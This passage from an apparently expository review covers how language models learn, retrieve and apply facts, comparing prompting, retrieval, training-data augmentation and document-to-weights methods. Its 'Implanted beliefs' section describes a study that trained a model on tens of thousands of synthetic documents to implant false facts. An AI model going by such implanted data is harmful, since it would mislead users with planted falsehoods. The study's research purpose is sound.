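If this is right, damage to the hippocampus should impair latent learning, but the evidence is mixed. Daniel Kimble and Edward Greene reported in 1968 that rats with such damage showed no latent learning, but in 1982 Kimble and two other colleagues found evidence of it in rats with hippocampal damage. Lampinen and colleagues cite two studies of people by Catherine Myers and colleagues, one from 2003 as evidence that latent learning can depend on the hippocampus and the surrounding region, and one from 2000 as evidence that some of it may not.

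They conclude that memory for individual experiences contributes to some kinds of latent learning, though perhaps not to all. Their experiments with transformers show that a system with both kinds of memory can solve problems on which weights alone fail. This makes the proposal plausible, but it does not rule out other solutions and cannot settle how the brain achieves latent learning.

### Finding the right document

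Oracle retrieval leaves out deciding which of millions of documents matter for the present question, which may be the hardest part of using a memory. Many commercial systems make this selection with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection and adds what it finds to the prompt. In tests of such systems, the retrieved text often contains the answer word for word, and training on that text might have worked just as well. The codebooks and reversals show a further benefit of retrieval, because the retrieved document implies the answer without stating it in the required form.

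Documents with latent information may also be harder to find. A search for "Who taught Aristotle?" will easily find "Plato taught Aristotle", since the two share most of their words. But a search for the home town of Mara's boss may miss "Otto's home town is Arlow". The system first has to find out that Otto is the boss, and then search for Otto's home town.

Retrieving more documents to be safe can hurt performance. The 2026 version of *Latent learning* adds an experiment in which Lampinen and colleagues increased the number of retrieved memories while keeping the dataset the same size. Performance on the test fell as the number grew.

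Instead of relying on retrieval, developers can add likely inferences to the training data. But they then have to guess in advance which uses will matter, which retrieval avoids because the search happens after someone asks a question.

### When the prompt is not enough

Small models can do worse with information in the prompt than after training on it. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version of the same model, fine-tuning worked better than putting the information in the prompt on some tests, including syllogisms.

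*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a theoretical way to interpret such cases. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model's memory retains them, the model has access to all the information they contain. Any advantage of fine-tuning is then a lower bound on how much of that information the model fails to use. The argument applies only loosely to Flash-8B, because for large datasets the prompt contained only a sample of the documents.

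It does not strictly apply when GPT-3.5 tries to identify unnamed cities either, because fine-tuning used far more documents than the prompt contained. But the prompt contained more than enough distances to locate a city, so GPT-3.5 must have failed mostly because it used the prompt poorly.

A model that has only been pretrained can fail to combine facts from even a few short sentences. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* also tested a two-hop question whose facts were all in the prompt. The prompt contained three people's birth years, and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people. The question asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The model had to find the matching person and then that person's birth year, without writing out any intermediate steps.

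Guessing at random among the three years would be right 33 per cent of the time. The transformers with 8 billion weights were right about 50 per cent of the time, and every other model scored within five percentage points of random guessing. When 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements, the larger transformers lost most of their small advantage. They could still find a single stated birth year almost perfectly at that length, so the difficulty was in connecting the two statements.

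Llama 2 13B did not show this weakness in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where it answered a similar question about shared birth years perfectly when the facts were in its prompt. That model had more weights and further training, and its prompts may have contained fewer competing names.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who wrote Part 4.2, attributes the failure largely to a lack of suitable examples in pretraining text. In earlier experiments with small models and artificial data, a modified transformer quickly learned to follow chains of facts in its prompt when such chains appeared throughout training. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple examples of reasoning from context early in pretraining, while the model is still acquiring most of its knowledge. The experiments in Part 4.2 did not test this advice on models with 8 billion weights.

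## Can training store knowledge in a more flexible form?

If a model can reverse a statement in its prompt, developers can add the reversals it writes to the training data, which makes the latent information explicit. Researchers call this augmentation, and it is the most common remedy for facts that a model can recite but not use.

### Writing out the implications

Lampinen and colleagues tried two kinds of augmentation when they compared fine-tuning with prompting in Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024). In local augmentation, a language model receives one training sentence at a time and writes rewordings and inferences from it alone. The instructions include examples, such as inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". In global augmentation, the model receives the whole training set and writes the conclusions it can draw by linking one document to the rest. The researchers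 then fine-tuned Gemini on the enlarged dataset.

Augmentation made fine-tuning about as accurate on the invented celebrities as putting the dataset in the prompt. It also helped with reversed comparisons and syllogisms, again without written reasoning. On the hierarchy of invented categories, augmented fine-tuning often worked better than putting the dataset in the prompt. Categories remained hard when the documents stated only one fact about them.

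A model that writes its own training data may also write falsehoods. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, therefore added a check:

1. The model takes a statement and writes others that it implies or contradicts.
2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the method selects the most probable combination that is logically consistent.
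3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements in that combination that count as true.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan", 0.3 to an implication, "Japan had no emperor after 1912", and 0.8 to a contradiction, "Meiji's son became emperor". If the first statement is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the combination scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the first statement is false, the best combination scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The second score is higher, so the method rejects the first statement, which the model would have accepted if it were considered alone. When developers supply a fact they trust, they treat it as certain, and the check only discards text that conflicts with it.

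The table shows how Llama 2 7B (2023) did on reverse questions about people. The researchers accepted only exact answers, which ruled out written reasoning.

| Order in training | Right in reverse, fine-tuning alone (%) | Right in reverse, with implications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 2.2 | 48.3 |
| Name, then description | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| Description, then name | 3.0 | 15.7 |

Akyürek and colleagues also taught the model new facts and asked questions that required combining them with others, such as who is married to the new prime minister. With ten new facts, the model answered 0.7 per cent of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 20 per cent after training on implications. The score rose to 41.7 per cent when the model first recalled related facts and wrote implications that combined them with the new one. With 1,000 new facts, the best version scored only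 15.4 per cent.

### From sentences to books

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) applied augmentation to 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the important people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how each pair or triplet is related in that document. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B (2024) on the 455 million tokens of new text this produced.

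The model then answered four-option questions about the texts without seeing them, and could reason in writing first. Its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. With relevant passages retrieved from the texts and added to the prompt, the original model scored 60.4 per cent and the trained model scored 62.6. Training on the original texts alone slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Training on rewordings of the texts helped, but adding more of them brought much smaller gains than adding more EntiGraph text.

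Yang and colleagues explain the gradual improvement by treating facts as links between items. If a document links A to B and B to C, a model that only memorises will store these two links but not the one from A to C. EntiGraph picks pairs at random and writes out the links between them. If a missing link has a probability *a* of being added in each round, the probability that it is still missing after *t* rounds is

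(1 − a)^t.

After 100 rounds, a link with a probability of 0.01 per round has about a 37 per cent chance of not having appeared, compared with 90 per cent for a link with a probability of 0.001. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first and then more slowly. It can never exceed the share of pairs that the original documents connect, because augmentation only rearranges what those documents already imply.

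### Repeating a fact or varying it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit comes from variety. They taught invented facts to Qwen3 models (2025) with 4 and 8 billion weights and written reasoning switched off. Most of the facts contradicted common knowledge, for example that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

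In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a practical situation and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The test used new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. Lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact about Zorvathine. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model states the fact but doesn't apply it.

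The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements, but 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. The result was similar for both sizes of model. For the smaller model, it did not matter whether the researchers trained all the weights or only a small added set.

The varied examples included worked consequences, so they might have helped only by showing the model what kind of answer to give. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated statement did not consistently improve performance on the questions that required using the fact. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar benefits from varied restatements, including *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025).

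However, part of the improvement over the control may come from how the model answers rather than how it stores the fact. A model trained on only one sentence may repeat it whatever the question, whereas training on varied prompts teaches the model to respond to what someone asked.

This control also seems to conflict with the poor results of rewording in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The difference may come from the material, since most questions about Zorvathine need one new fact and some ordinary knowledge, while questions about a book may require links between passages, which rewording does not supply.

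### Learning one fact after another

Varied examples had a larger advantage when the models learned 20 facts one after another. After learning the last fact, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first 19 when it had learned all the facts from repeated statements, and 46 per cent when it had learned them from varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 per cent.

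In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. The table gives the percentage of strictly correct answers about the first fact after all the training.

| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

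How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. Varied examples protected the facts the model already had, but not the fact they taught.

The forgotten facts partly remained in the weights. The researchers looked at facts taught by repetition for which the model failed every question after the last of the 20 updates. Learning such a fact had raised the log-probability of its statement, and typically 69 per cent of this rise remained. About 69 per cent of the wrong answers contained something from a fact taught later. The model may have kept much of what it learned but become more likely to answer with content from more recent facts.

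The size of the updates may explain some of these differences. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting.

### Medical updates

Real updates also become less useful as questions move away from the form in which a model learned them. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 6,196 comparisons of cancer treatments in clinical studies. A typical update states that one treatment is inferior to another for colon cancer. The researchers tested 12 ways of adding such updates to five open models from 2024 and 2025 with 4 or 8 billion weights. They used 283 updates from 2025 onwards, which the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining.

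The table shows the average change in score after continued training, the approach that carried over best to other questions.

| Question | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The comparison as taught | +49 |
| The same comparison, reworded | +36 |
| The two treatments in the opposite order | +19 |
| An open question about which treatment is better | About 0 |
| A request for a recommendation that does not mention the comparison | About 0 |

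With the right evidence in the prompt, the models improved by roughly 20 to 50 points, depending on the type of question, so they were capable of the harder tasks. The gain on reversed comparisons may overstate the models' ability, because neither treatment was better in 43 per cent of all the comparisons in the benchmark, and the answer to such a question stays the same when the treatments are swapped.

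With continued training, models also lost 20 to 30 points of their gains on earlier updates as new ones arrived. None of the 12 methods trained models on written-out implications, so the results do not show whether this would help with the two hardest types of question.

### Implanted beliefs

Training on far more text about each fact can make such indirect uses possible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted facts, most of them false, in Llama 3.3 70B (2024), one at a time. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Language models then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, partly to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated answers.

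One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and let it write out its reasoning. Across 24 facts, the model's answers to such requests usually agreed with the implanted fact if the fact was reasonably plausible. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

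The method was less reliable for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Some of the inferences in the tests of indirect use may also have been explicit in the training data, which would weaken those tests. The original descriptions included implications of each fact, and 40,000 documents leave room for many more.

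### Turning a document straight into weights

Other methods aim to make a model answer as if a document were in its prompt. In context distillation, a copy of the model without the document learns to imitate the answers of a copy with it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to do this in one step. Given a new document, the network produces a small set of additional weights for the language model in less than a second.

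On SQuAD, where the answers are phrases from the passage, Gemma 2 2B (2024) using these weights achieved 82.5 per cent of the score it had with the passage in its prompt. The figure was about 66 per cent on DROP, which requires operations such as counting, and about 86 per cent on questions that joined facts from longer texts. These tests require more than recall, but each question concerns only the text the network has just converted. They do not test whether the model can reverse a fact or combine one document with another it learned separately.

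*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With the additional weights, the model correctly predicted 84.9 per cent of the tokens in unseen documents, about 22 percentage points more than without them. This accuracy measures only how well the model can reproduce a document.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report a more demanding test in *Cortex*. In their method, a model writes questions based on how people might use a document, then answers them with the document in view. A copy without the document learns to match both the answers and the original's internal activations. One version of the method adjusts existing connections in the feed-forward networks, and the other adds new ones.

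Zhang and colleagues made 50 successive factual updates to Qwen 2.5 14B (2024). Afterwards, both versions answered about 95 per cent of direct questions correctly. On questions that required a further inference, the version with new connections scored 49 per cent and the other 31 per cent. Forgetting explains little of this weakness, because the scores were only 52 and 36 per cent immediately after each update.

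The researchers also tested Doc-to-LoRA on a Qwen3 model (2025), averaging its scores on direct, reworded and inferential questions. Doc-to-LoRA achieved 95 per cent of the benefit of having the information in the prompt when the model learned a single fact, but only 24 per cent when it learned a batch of facts together.

### Does augmentation have to guess the future?

Augmentation makes information explicit only for the uses that its text covers. Lampinen and colleagues included reversals in their instructions and then tested reversals. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt designed for the reversal test could generate all the test answers, so they used a general prompt, and the model still got most of the reverse questions wrong. Reversed text and masked training have the same limitation.

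Writing out every combination of items is impractical. A document with 30 important items has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, and one with 60 has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triplets. EntiGraph leaves out groups of four or more, as well as all combinations of items from different documents.

The best reply to this objection is that a model may not need a training example of every way to use a fact. Training on O'Neill and colleagues' rewordings narrowed the gap on questions that required applying a fact, even though no training text showed a fact being applied. In the earlier experiments with artificial biographies, training on varied texts about some people made facts about other people easier to extract. Yang and colleagues' model could also compare two articles by the same author even though no training text had combined them, but this was a single example.

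This reply is limited because O'Neill and colleagues' example questions all name Zorvathine, so the model can start from the name under which it learned the fact. Varied wording helped much less when a question started elsewhere. In the earlier fine-tuning experiments, models trained on 30 paraphrases of each invented fact still could not reverse a fact or combine two of them without written reasoning. Rewording seems to give a model more ways to use a fact when the question names its subject, but to reach the fact from another starting point, the model usually needs training text that starts there too.

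A more direct test would be to augment the training data with every kind of inference except one, then test the model on the missing kind. If the model succeeded, augmentation would have taught it something more general than the inferences in its training data.

### Paying before or after the question

Augmentation does computation in advance that a model would otherwise do at inference, so it makes sense only if people will ask enough questions. EntiGraph produced about 350 tokens for every token of the original texts, which averaged about 5,000 tokens each. A model that answered each question with a whole text in its prompt would need to answer 91,000 questions to read as many tokens as EntiGraph wrote, and Yang and colleagues' test had only 4,609. The real break-even point is higher, because writing a token or training on it also takes more computation than reading one.

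Doc-to-LoRA makes each update much faster. For questions that required combining facts from long texts, it took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds per text, while context distillation with 25 generated questions took almost eight minutes and gave worse results. However, developers first have to train the second network, and Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts to do so. Storing a document in the weights can also greatly reduce the memory needed to answer questions about it. Gemma 2 2B needed over 12 gigabytes of additional memory with a 128,000-token document in its prompt, but less than 50 megabytes with the information in its weights.

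Retrieval needs little preparation, but the system has to search and read for every question, and it may not find the right document. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the right article was almost always among the results, and retrieval worked better than training alone. In MedKIT, a standard keyword search put the right evidence among its top three results only about 40 per cent of the time, and accuracy on the updates themselves rose by just 11 points.

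Repeated training can damage a model's other abilities, which retrieval leaves intact. When O'Neill and colleagues taught 20 facts to Qwen3-4B with varied examples, its average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81 to 62.3 per cent.
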